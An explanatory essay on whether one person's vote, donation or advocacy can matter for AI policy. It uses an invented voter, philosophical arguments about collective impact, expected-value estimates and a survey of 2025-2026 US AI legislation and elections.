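# Individual Responsibility for AI Policy: Votes, Donations and Advocacy

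## What is asked of one person when AI policy is decided by many?

AI governance is the set of laws, regulations, agreements and company commitments that steer how people build and use powerful artificial intelligence. In a democracy, many people influence it by electing legislators, funding campaigns, and writing, marching and lobbying for the rules they want. Almost none of them can decide the outcome alone. Moral philosophers have long debated such situations, usually using elections, climate change or meat-eating as examples, and their arguments apply to AI policy with little adjustment.

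Dana, an invented bookkeeper in Buffalo, New York, has a vote, about six free hours a month and $300 to give away this year. She thinks AI policy is among the most important things her government will decide in her lifetime. Her problem is the same whether she wants stricter rules or fears that strict rules will deprive the country of cures and jobs. She reasons that the candidates for Congress in her district will finish thousands of votes apart, that nobody will notice $300 in a campaign that spends millions, and that her senators have already heard from thousands of people who agree with her. She concludes that the country will get the same AI policy whatever she does, so she may as well spend the evening with her children.

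### The argument for staying home

Dana faces what philosophers call the inefficacy problem. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) says it arises whenever enough people could avoid or reduce a serious harm by choosing one way, but one person's choice to do so does not seem to make a difference. An act makes a difference if the outcome would have been different without it, as when a single juror holds out and prevents a conviction.

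Nefsky's standard illustration comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand men lie in the desert in agonizing thirst, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, whose contents will be divided equally among the men. If most people pour, the suffering ends. But any one pint gives each man only an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which is too little to feel. The question is why any one person should pour.

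Applied to Dana, the argument looks like this:

1. If enough people contribute to good AI policy, they can avoid or reduce serious harm.
2. Dana's contribution will not make a difference to whether they do.
3. A contribution that will not make a difference does not help to bring the outcome about.
4. If her contribution does not help, Dana has no reason to make it.
5. So Dana has no reason to contribute.

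The conclusion follows from premises 2, 3 and 4. Premise 1 is there because it makes the conclusion disturbing: everyone on Dana's side can run the same argument, and if they all act on it they lose something they could have had. (Someone who thinks AI policy achieves nothing will reject premise 1, and has no puzzle to solve.)

Many philosophers deny premise 2. Outcomes often change when the number of contributions reaches a threshold. When 100 senators vote, for example, an amendment passes with the fifty-first yes. Dana cannot rule out that her side will be exactly one contribution short without her. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, compares this with pulling the trigger of a gun that has one loaded chamber among several. Pulling the trigger will probably do no harm, but the chance of harm is still a reason not to do it. On this view Dana should consider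 expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. A letter with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning an amendment worth $50,000 to the public has an expected value of $50, though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

This reply shows that premise 2 is ambiguous. If it means that Dana's vote certainly makes no difference, it is false of any election that could end in a tie. If it means that her vote almost certainly makes no difference, it is true, but then premise 3 has to cover acts with a small chance of deciding the outcome, and it is much less obvious that such acts do not help. Whether the chance is large enough to motivate anyone depends on the numbers. The size of the possible effect also matters. Chappell (2020), in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, takes up a distinction from Nefsky's earlier work between a tiny chance of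 a large effect, as with a vote, and a chance of an effect that is itself tiny. Dana's $300 looks more like the latter, since it may well pay for something, but not for very much.

Venkatesh also lists several bad reasons for believing premise 2. One is that the problem will still exist whatever Dana does, which ignores that she might change how severe it is. Another is that her part in such a huge problem is small, but a small effect is still an effect. Venkatesh does think one argument for premise 2 is sound, and calls it pre-emption. If Dana does not act, someone else will do the same thing in her place, as when a phone bank has a waiting list of volunteers. An expected value argument for volunteering fails in that case, because someone else would have made even the call that wins over a senator.

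Nefsky disputes premise 3. In the earlier essay *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky describes people who planned to vote for Hillary Clinton against Donald Trump because they thought a ballot would make some small but real progress toward putting Clinton in the White House. Nefsky conjectures that these voters had a notion of helping that did not involve margins at all, so they were not miscalculating the odds of a one-vote margin. Nefsky thinks they were right to see helping this way. But Nefsky agrees that some contributions are superfluous, so anyone who rejects premise 3 has to explain which ones help and which do not, without relying on the idea of making a difference.

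That leaves premise 4. Even if Dana's contribution does nothing for the outcome, she might have another reason to make it, such as what a vote expresses or fairness to the people who do their share. Nefsky accepts that such reasons exist, but thinks they can't solve the problem without some account of how the act helps.

### Reason, duty and blame

Even if one of these replies works, it is unclear whether it shows that Dana has a reason to contribute, that she has a duty to contribute, or that people may blame her if AI policy goes badly. It is easy to confuse these three claims when discussing cases like hers.

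A reason counts in favor of an act but can be outweighed by other reasons, such as a sick child at home. If Dana has a duty, staying home is wrong unless something justifies it. Nefsky points out that the inefficacy problem threatens both, because if contributing is useless, Dana has no reason to do it, let alone a duty. But showing that Dana has a reason does not by itself establish a duty. If a letter has an expected value of fifty cents, Dana has a reason to write it, and hardly anyone would say that fifty cents makes it wrong to skip.

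Responsibility can be backward-looking or forward-looking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* entry gives the examples of a captain who is responsible for a shipwreck and a parent who is responsible for looking after a child. The captain is liable to praise or blame for an outcome that has happened, while the parent has a duty to do something about an outcome from now on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) entry, which uses these labels for groups, ties forward-looking responsibility to remedying a harm and keeping it from recurring, without assigning blame. A person can have either kind without the other. For example, a legislator who takes a seat in Albany in January 2027 has a forward-looking responsibility for gaps in AI laws that earlier members wrote, but is not to blame for them.

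People also seem open to blame even when their acts made no difference. An outcome is overdetermined when it has more contributions than it needed, so that no single one was necessary. One example is the US Senate's 99 to 1 vote on July 1, 2025, to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, recounted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Any one of the 99 could have stayed home without changing the result, but it would be odd to infer that none of them deserves credit or blame for it.

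Nefsky discusses a grimmer version. A is about to shoot B dead, and C, who knows this, fires at the same moment. C's bullet makes no difference to B, but most people would still blame C. Nefsky warns against treating the shooting as an instance of the inefficacy problem, because B's death is already settled, which makes the case closed. In an open case, the outcome still depends on what people do next. For Dana, the November 2026 election is closed, but the AI bills of 2027 are open. An explanation of why C should hold fire may therefore not explain why Dana should write to her senator.

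### Where AI policy gets made

Dana's vote usually affects AI policy through the people she elects. Voters occasionally decide part of it directly. In the 2026 elections, they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

In Congress, a bill normally has to get through committee, win a majority in both chambers and then get the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Many bills stall early. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a single bill of that scope would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the two split it into 11.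 Bills from the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The pair's separate FRONTIER Act would make developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable systems, publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. That bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. People whose representative sits on that committee can press someone who is handling the text, but Dana may not be one of them.

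States have been quicker. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group that wants one national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. New York's RAISE Act was one of them. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the legislature passed it in June 2025, and that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, then signed the final version on March 27, 2026. A new state office can now write rules under it. Dana could have sent a letter at any of these stages, and she can still send one about the rules. She also helps elect the state attorney general, who announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* guide.

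From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements but allows 15 days to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* summary.

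The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, but the directly elected European Parliament and the ministers of the member states had to agree on the text. They did so in 2024. An EU citizen can influence the Act through both European and national elections. Dana can vote in neither, although the Act binds American companies that put their models on the European market.

Companies also make policy through promises. On September 29, 2026, six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by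 December 31 and set further dates in January. Nobody outside the companies and the White House had a vote on these commitments, so Dana would have to influence them from outside, as a customer or by complaining publicly.

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models. Trump has tried to hold back state laws through Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that more protective state laws would survive. Lawmakers are still divided on whether federal rules should override state ones at all, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

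The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a bill that Trump opposes would need dozens of Republicans to become law. Public opinion puts some pressure on lawmakers. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and in a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Neither figure is much evidence of which law people want. The exit poll question combined AI with data centers, so a voter angry about electricity prices could call them a major factor without having any view on frontier models.

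### A vote, $300 and six hours a month

Dana's three resources work differently, so an argument about one may fail for another. In each case, what matters is her marginal contribution, which is what one more vote, dollar, letter or hour adds, given what everyone else does.

Voting takes Dana an hour or so, plus however long she spends finding out what the candidates think. In federal elections, only adult citizens may vote, and only once. All votes in a race count equally, and the winner changes at a single threshold, so votes beyond that threshold don't affect who wins. Dana also can't vote for a candidate's position on AI separately from the rest of the platform.

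Donations are less equal than votes, since a donor with $3 million can give ten thousand times what Dana can. Federal law caps gifts to candidates and bars most foreign nationals from giving, though permanent residents may. It sets no cap on gifts to a super PAC, a political committee that may spend without limit but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Recipients pool donations and spend them on mailings, staff time and advertisements, so donations face many small thresholds rather than the single large one in an election. Later dollars usually buy less than earlier ones.

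Advocacy mostly takes time, and almost anyone can do it, including teenagers and foreigners who can neither vote nor donate. No one officially counts it. A letter works only if it changes what a particular person does. The thousandth copy of a form letter may add almost nothing, while a single letter pointing out a drafting error can get a clause rewritten. Well-placed advocates can fail too. In May 2026 CCIA wrote to Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, asking him to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

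People can also pool their hours and money in a campaign. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. In early December, the group Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development. Dana's $300 would be at most 0.03% of that campaign's budget.

The new majorities will start on their AI bills in January 2027, and the next regular election for Congress is in November 2028. For most of the time that members are writing and negotiating those bills, Dana will be able to use her $300 and her free hours but won't be able to vote.

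## How likely is one vote to matter, and is that likely enough?

The standard way to judge whether Dana's hour at the polls in November 2028 would be well spent is a short formula:

value of voting = probability of deciding the election × (value of the better result − value of the worse result)

If the answer is higher than the cost of voting, Dana has a reason to vote. In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs pointed out that, by this reasoning, hardly anyone should. Suppose the better candidate would leave Dana $1,000 better off, and she has a 1 in 300,000 chance of deciding the race. Her vote is then worth a third of a cent to her. Yet millions of people vote, which is known as the paradox of voting.

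The paradox is about selfish voters, though, and Dana's interest in AI policy isn't selfish. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, asks what a voter should do who counts everyone's interests equally. If the better candidate is worth $1,000 to each of 300,000 people, the stakes are $300 million, and a 1 in 300,000 chance of that is worth $1,000. A larger electorate makes a deciding vote less likely, but it also means that more people gain from a good result. So it matters a great deal how fast the chance falls as the electorate grows. (The formula takes for granted that Dana has picked out the better candidate, and it gives no weight to the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a vote can help cause a win without deciding it.)

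### Voters as coins

On one popular model, the chance falls catastrophically fast. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, in their 1993 book *Democracy and Decision*, treat an election as a series of coin tosses. If a candidate has 51% support, each voter is a coin with a 51% chance of landing on that candidate's side, and no coin affects any other. With an even number n of other voters and a lean of p, the chance of an exact tie is

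C(n, n/2) × p^(n/2) × (1 − p)^(n/2)

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to pick half of the voters. For 300,000 voters and a 51% lean, this comes to about 10^-29, which is roughly the chance of correctly calling 96 tosses of a fair coin in a row. At exactly 50%, the same formula gives about 1 in 690.

One percentage point makes that much difference because independent tosses average out. With 300,000 tosses, the total typically lands within about 270 votes of its expected value. With a 51% lean, the expected value is 3,000 votes above a tie, which is 11 times that distance.

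In 2011 the philosopher Jason Brennan (a different Brennan) used the model to estimate the value of a vote. He imagined an election with as many voters as the 2004 presidential election, a favorite with 50.5% support, and a public benefit of $33 billion if the favorite wins. A vote for the favorite was worth $4.77 × 10^-2650. When Barnett reran the example with support at exactly 50%, a vote was worth more than $1 million.

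Barnett's best evidence against the model is that it makes upsets almost impossible. With 500,000 voters and a favorite at 50.5%, the underdog would win or tie less than once in a trillion elections. Candidates who are one point behind in the polls win far more often than that. In *Casting the Decisive Vote*, the philosopher Toby Ord adds a real election that the model practically rules out. In 1985, control of the upper house in Victoria, an Australian state with about 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote in one province.

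The problem is probably the assumption that voters are independent. They read the same news and pay the same prices, so they tend to shift together, and nobody knows beforehand exactly where they will end up. The Republican Brad Finstad won Minnesota's 1st congressional district by 17 points in 2024, according to FOX 9's *Jake Johnson continues to lead in Minnesota's 1st Congressional District* (2026). In November 2026 he lost to Jake Johnson by 162,837 votes to 163,154, according to the recount totals in The Rio Times' *Minnesota Recount Flips a US House Seat* (2026), with certification due on December 8. A forecaster who had assigned each of those voters a fixed 58% chance of choosing Finstad would have put the odds of that result at effectively zero.

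### Barnett's case for voting

Barnett shows that voting is worth the cost if two conditions hold. The average benefit per citizen of electing the better candidate must be more than twice the cost of voting (the stakes condition), and the probability of casting a decisive vote must be at least 1 in N, where N is the number of citizens (the chances condition).

The word "twice" is there because of ties. If everyone else splits evenly and Dana stays home, something like a coin toss picks the winner, and her side wins half the time anyway. Her vote therefore adds only half of the full benefit. Write B for the total benefit, b for the average benefit per citizen (so B = b × N), d for the chance of a decisive vote and c for the cost. Then

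½ × B × d = ½ × b × N × d ≥ ½ × b > c

The chances condition gives the middle step, since N × d is at least 1, and the stakes condition gives the last.

High-stakes elections can easily meet the stakes condition. Barnett points out that the US government was collecting about $10,000 per citizen each year, so a president who spent it 5% more efficiently would be worth $500 per citizen. If Dana values her hour at $25, the condition requires a benefit of only $50 per citizen.

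The chances condition looks much less plausible. Barnett derives it without any detailed model, from three assumptions about how everyone else votes:

1. The underdog has at least a 10% chance of winning.
2. If the favorite fails to get a majority, there is at least an even chance that the two candidates finish within ten percentage points of each other. Barnett checked US Senate races from 2010 to 2018 and found twelve upsets, of which eleven were that close.
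3. An exact tie is at least as likely as any given larger defeat for the favorite. A favorite who is polling at 52%, for instance, is likelier to end up with exactly 50% than with exactly 47%. Barnett calls this Partial Unimodality, because it holds whenever the curve of possible results has a single peak on the favorite's side.

Now suppose Dana's district is competitive and has 300,000 other voters. Since the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, there is at least a 10% chance that the favorite gets half the vote or less. At least half of that probability, or 5%, falls where the favorite gets between 45% and 50%. That range, from 135,000 to 150,000 votes, contains about 15,000 possible totals. If they were all equally likely, each would have a probability of 5% ÷ 15,000, or 1 in 300,000. A tie is at least as likely as any of the others, so its chance is at least 1 in 300,000. More generally,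 the minimum chance of a tie is ten times the underdog's chance of winning divided by the number of other voters. In an even race in this district, that minimum rises to 1 in 60,000.

Ord independently reached a similar result from fewer assumptions. If the curve of possible results has one peak, then on at least one side of the tie, results get steadily more likely toward the tie. The chance of a tie is lowest if the probability on that side is spread evenly over all n/2 possible totals, so it is at least 2p/n, where p is the underdog's chance of winning. If the underdog has a 10% chance in a district of 300,000 voters, Dana has at least a 1 in 1.5 million chance of deciding the race. Ord's minimum is one-fifth of Barnett's figure because it allows for upsets often being landslides. Senate history suggests they aren't, so Barnett's figure is the better guide for a close congressional race.

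Back in Brennan's $33 billion election, a 1 in N chance makes a vote worth about $135.

### The premise in dispute

In the main published reply, *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, Liron and Enoch (2023) accept the algebra and agree that many elections meet the stakes condition and that upsets are usually narrow. They dispute only Partial Unimodality.

They describe several ways in which a tie could be less likely than a defeat by a few points, all involving a candidate called Daisy who is polling at 52%. Pollsters may struggle to reach one group of voters, in which case Daisy will get about 52% if they have corrected for the problem and about 48% if they haven't. A terrorist attack just before the election might move 4% of voters away from her all at once, or 4% of voters might follow a guru who may still change his mind. The closeness of the polls might itself bring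 out a minority that usually stays home and favors her opponent. In each case, the curve of possible results has two peaks with a dip between them, and the dip can fall at 50%.

Such things do happen. Liron and Enoch cite research showing that some 2016 polls included too few white voters without college degrees. Their other evidence is weaker. It is a 2014 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver in which Republicans were more likely to finish with 49 or 50 Senate seats than with 51. But the forecast counts seats across the country, while Barnett's premise is about vote shares within one race. Liron and Enoch also say they have no estimate of how often the premise fails.

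Barnett's conclusion can hold even when Partial Unimodality fails. In the polling case, 52% and 48% are equally likely to be the true center. If the result varies around the true center with a standard deviation of one point, a result of exactly 48% is nearly four times as likely as a tie, so Partial Unimodality is false. Yet with 300,000 voters the chance of a tie is still about 1 in 56,000, far above Barnett's floor. It drops below 1 in 300,000 only if the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.7 points, and forecasts of House races are much less precise than that. Ord had considered a harsher version, in which a voter expects a landslide but doesn't know for whom. If the underdog has a 5% chance in each of the two scenarios, the floor is still 1 in 10n, or 1 in 3 million for 300,000 voters.

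The reply shows that Barnett's premise isn't safe to assume everywhere, and it should worry voters in places where one leader controls a bloc. But the argument probably fails for this reason in few competitive American elections. It fails in far more American elections because they aren't competitive.

### Safe seats and the Electoral College

Both floors fall as the underdog's chance of winning falls. If that chance is 1%, Ord's floor is 1 in 15 million for a district of 300,000. In *A new argument for estimating the probability*, the statistician Andrew Gelman endorses Ord's reasoning but reminds a reader that the probability can be lower than 1 in n in a one-sided race. Between 15 and 20 million Californians vote for president, and the chance of a tie there is far smaller than 1 in 20 million.

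Most House seats look one-sided too. In March 2026, Public Opinion Strategies' *2026 Midterm Elections Overview* (2026) counted only 36 of the 435 as toss-ups or leaning toward one party, and each party held 18 of them. If those were the only seats where the underdog had a real chance, Barnett's argument would apply to about one House voter in twelve.

But the labels turned out to be unreliable. Democrats went on to flip more than 40 Republican-held seats, according to The Miami Hurricane's *Maria Elvira Salazar wins Florida’s 27th Congressional District following recount* (2026). The March list included only 18 Republican seats, so more than half of the seats that flipped were not on it. A voter who called a seat "safe" that spring should often have given the underdog a chance nearer 10% than 1%. Still, neither party expects a contest in most districts, and Dana believes she lives in one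 of them. In such a district, the primary may be the election that matters. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June.

Dana's 2028 ballot will also include the presidency. Under the Electoral College, her vote would decide the election only if New York were tied and its electors would determine the national winner. Those two conditions would hardly ever occur together, because if a state as Democratic as New York were tied, the Republican would almost certainly have won enough other states already. Gelman, Silver and the economist Aaron Edlin estimated from polls and past results that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. The chance was much higher than that for swing-state voters and much lower for voters in Dana's position.

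A national popular vote would even this out, and it might also raise voters' average chance of being decisive. Gelman and Katz (2001) prove in *How Much Does a Vote Count?* that this average is higher under a simple majority rule than under any system that groups voters into blocs. However, their proof uses the fair-coin version of the model, in which everyone votes at random, and real elections contradict that version.

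### Were people voting on AI?

Even a voter who decides a seat doesn't decide an AI law. She chooses between two candidates who also differ on taxes, immigration and much else, and who may not differ on AI at all. The November 2026 polls can help show how hard voters pressed candidates to differ on AI, though their results seem to vary widely.

*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a major factor. Together these are the 56% from the question that combined AI with data centers. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal found AI last on the list of what drove people's votes, at 1%.

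The gap mostly reflects what the pollsters asked. Voters could call any number of issues major. In the exit poll results that CBS News (2026) published, about nine in ten called government corruption a major issue, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. By comparison, 56% is not especially high. When voters had to name a single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

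There is some evidence that the issue moved votes. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 48% of people who opposed local data centers planned to vote for the Democrat for the House and 25% for the Republican. The link held after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But this is still a correlation, and people who dislike the AI industry may have disliked the Trump administration for other reasons. A majority of Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, and Republicans mostly voted Republican anyway, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

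AI was probably one complaint among several for many voters and the deciding issue for very few. Candidates therefore had good reason to take a position on data centers, and much less reason to say how they would vote on audits or incident reports for frontier models. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a funding network that wants light regulation, backed many candidates without much of a record on AI. One of its top beneficiaries, the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams, called for federal guardrails. Voters who wanted to choose between candidates on AI policy would often have had to guess.

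Some winners did see a message in the results. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, said the new majority must make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). If legislators take a large margin as an instruction, a vote in a lopsided race may do a little good even though it doesn't decide the outcome. But one ballot barely changes the margin, and nobody can tell from it whether the voter was thinking about AI.

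### One seat among 435

A House member then has to make a difference in the House. Ord's method also works for this step if we treat the members as a second electorate. If the side likely to lose a House vote has a 10% chance of winning, each of the 435 members has at least a 1 in 2,175 chance of deciding it.

Suppose a federal AI law would be worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans, and Dana lives in a competitive district with 300,000 other voters. The values below and the chances in the third and fifth rows are invented for illustration.

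| Step | Chance | Expected value left |
|---|---|---|
| The law passes, for certain | – | $34 billion |
| Dana's vote settles who wins the seat | 1 in 600,000 | $56,667 |
| The two candidates would vote differently on the law | 1 in 2 | $28,333 |
| That one vote decides the bill in the House | 1 in 2,175 | $13 |
| The Senate and the president go along | 1 in 5 | $2.61 |

(The second row is Barnett's 1 in 300,000, halved because of the coin toss after a tie.)

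The result is $2.61 for an hour of Dana's time. If her district is so safe that the underdog has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, Barnett's floor falls by a factor of 100 and the result falls to about three cents.

These figures are rough and could be wrong in either direction. The chance of settling the seat is a lower bound, and the real chance may be several times higher. The chance of deciding the House vote is less certain because members of a party tend to vote together, which is the guru problem again with party leaders as the gurus. In the House that takes office in January, Democrats will hold at least 260 seats and need 218 for a majority, so one more or one fewer won't affect a party-line vote. Three House races were still heading to recounts on November 19, but none of them could change control of the chamber, according to The Rio Times' *Recounts Loom in Three Tight US House Races*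 (2026). The last step could also be less likely than 1 in 5, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and a president can veto whatever passes.

On the other hand, some members do much more than vote. According to NDTV Profit, the incoming members of the House include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, the architects of two sweeping state AI laws. A member who drafts and negotiates bills may affect AI law far more than one seat in 435 would suggest, so a vote in either district was probably worth more than the table implies. Someone who thinks a good law could prevent a catastrophe would also start from a much larger figure than $34 billion, though whether anyone should act on tiny chances of enormous stakes is a further question.

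For most voters, AI policy alone is a weak reason to spend an hour voting for Congress. But Dana can vote on every other office and issue on the ballot in the same trip, and the expected values of those votes add up. If the other votes are reason enough to go, the only extra time she needs to influence AI policy is the time it takes to find out where the candidates stand on it.

Several rows of the table also don't apply to some votes. A governor can sign or veto an AI bill alone, whereas a U.S. House member is one of 435. State legislatures have far fewer voters per seat than Congress, and they have passed most of the AI laws so far. Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026) reports that four New Hampshire state House candidates won by one vote in November. If any one of a winner's voters had stayed home, that race would have been tied. Local measures on data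 centers put a single issue to voters without relying on legislators to act for them, though some were only advisory. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) calls these measures the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot. They covered land use, power and water, but none set rules for how companies build or test frontier models.

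## What if a contribution is absorbed without any effect?

An election has one known threshold for changing the outcome, but Dana's political efforts between elections rarely do. If she writes to her senator about a frontier AI bill, some number of letters might change the office's position, but nobody has published that number, and the staff may not know it. Her letter might also shift the senator's views so slightly that it is unclear whether anything has changed. Philosophers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly using cases about theft, torture and buying chicken.

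### Beans, switches and drops of water

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred villagers sitting down to lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred baked beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each eats one villager's lunch, so each has obviously harmed someone. A week later they come back, and this time each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken more than one bean from any of them, which nobody would miss. Glover thought it absurd that the new method could make the theft harmless. He argued that where harm comes in degrees, a person who does a hundredth of a noticeable harm is responsible for that hundredth.

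Parfit took up the idea in 1984 with a case called the Harmless Torturers. A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly raises the current running through each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of a single press, but together the presses leave every victim in agony. Parfit used the case to argue that an act can be wrong because of its effects on people even if nobody could perceive those effects. He made the same point about imperceptible benefits with an example about giving drops of water to thirsty men.

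Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubts that unfelt harms can solve the problem. Pain is a matter of how things feel, so it is hard to see what an unfelt increase in pain would be. Kagan also objects to crediting each person with an equal share of the result. Suppose five people save 25 lives, but four would have been enough. Equal shares credit the fifth person with five lives, which seems to justify staying with the group instead of leaving to save someone else who will otherwise die. By Kagan's reasoning, Dana can't claim credit for a thousandth of an amendment just because she was one of a thousand people who wrote in.

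### A trigger somewhere

Kagan's own solution starts at a butcher's counter. The butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, and orders another crate each time 25 have sold. Most purchases therefore have no effect on the order. But a shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting the fate of 25 chickens. With crates of any size T, the expected effect of buying one chicken is

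(1 ÷ T) × T = 1 more chicken raised and killed

Kagan thinks every case of collective harm works like this. If many acts together cause a harm, at least one of them must trigger some of it. Someone who doesn't know which acts are the triggers should therefore expect her own act to have the average effect.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a senator's staff reconsider their position on an AI bill after every 1,000 letters they receive before the committee votes. Most reconsiderations change nothing, but a few lead to a better bill, and the average one is worth $20,000 to the public. The average letter is therefore worth $20.

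Dana's letter makes a difference only if the final total, including hers, is an exact multiple of 1,000. If the total is 2,000, then without her letter the office would have reconsidered once instead of twice, and the same is true of every other writer's letter. If the total is 2,346, nobody's letter makes a difference. That includes the 2,000th letter, because the next one to arrive would have taken its place. If Dana has no idea what the total will be, her letter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a thousand and an expected value of $20.

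Now suppose a friend in the mailroom tells Dana that about 200 letters have come in and the committee votes tomorrow. Kagan considers a similar case, in which a shopper learns that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. A 67th purchase can't affect the order, so its expected effect on chickens is zero. Dana's letter still has a tiny chance of making a difference, because a campaign might deliver a sack of letters overnight.

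| What Dana knows | Chance of completing a thousand | Expected value of her letter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the total | 1 in 1,000 | $20 |
| About 200 letters so far, with a 2% chance that a late campaign brings up to 2,000 more | 1 in 50,000 | 40 cents |
| About 200 letters so far, and certainly no late campaign | Practically zero | Practically nothing |
| Exactly 999 other letters will arrive | Certain | $20,000 |

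(In the second row, every total that the campaign could produce is equally likely.)

The timing of the vote matters as much as the number of letters. If the committee votes in eight months and several groups are organizing, 200 letters today are a poor guide to the final total, and Dana's figure is nearly back to $20. Kagan's average holds for people who don't know how close they are to a threshold, and the main objections to it concern how often real people are in that position.

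### When no one can find the trigger

Nefsky, who thinks that people can help without making a difference, objects that in some cases there may be no trigger, even an unknown one. As Venkatesh summarizes the argument, one more drop of water per man is too little ever to make anyone less thirsty, and any thresholds are too vague for a single drop to cross.

Kagan had tried to rule such cases out by imagining one victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches. The victim says he is not in pain when every switch is off and that he is when every switch is on. As the switches are turned on one by one, his answer has to change at some point, even if it only becomes more hesitant. Kagan concludes that at least one switch changes how the victim feels.

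Nefsky thinks this deals too quickly with an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox. Adding one grain of sand never turns a few grains into a heap, yet enough grains do make a heap. Philosophers still disagree about how to resolve the paradox, so Nefsky thinks we can't simply assume that a sharp line must exist. The victim's answers are also poor evidence. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, agrees with Nefsky that tissue damage a victim can't feel might change his answer.

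Hedden's own argument doesn't depend on the answers. If A is exactly as tall as B, and B is exactly as tall as C, then A is exactly as tall as C, and "exactly as painful as" works the same way. So if every setting of the machine were exactly as painful as the one before it, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, which is false. At least one switch must therefore change the pain, even if the victim could never tell which. Two settings that he can't tell apart may still differ, just as two rooms can differ in temperature when a thermometer gives the same reading for both.

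Chappell reaches a similar conclusion in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), arguing that many of Nefsky's examples use vague labels for something that changes by precise steps. For example, a lake contains a precise number of fish even though it may be vague whether that population is "healthy". In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Gunnemyr finds serious gaps in Kagan's argument but still defends the conclusion, arguing that the leading theories of vagueness all imply a threshold in every such case.

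Even if some step must change the outcome, it may not make the outcome better or worse. Hedden points out that two things can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. Careers in philosophy and journalism might be on a par, since adding $100 to one salary wouldn't settle the choice. Similarly, a letter could lead a senator to accept slightly stricter audits in exchange for slightly weaker reporting rules, and the new version of the law could be on a par with the old one. A long series of such changes could add up to a much better law even if no single change was an improvement.

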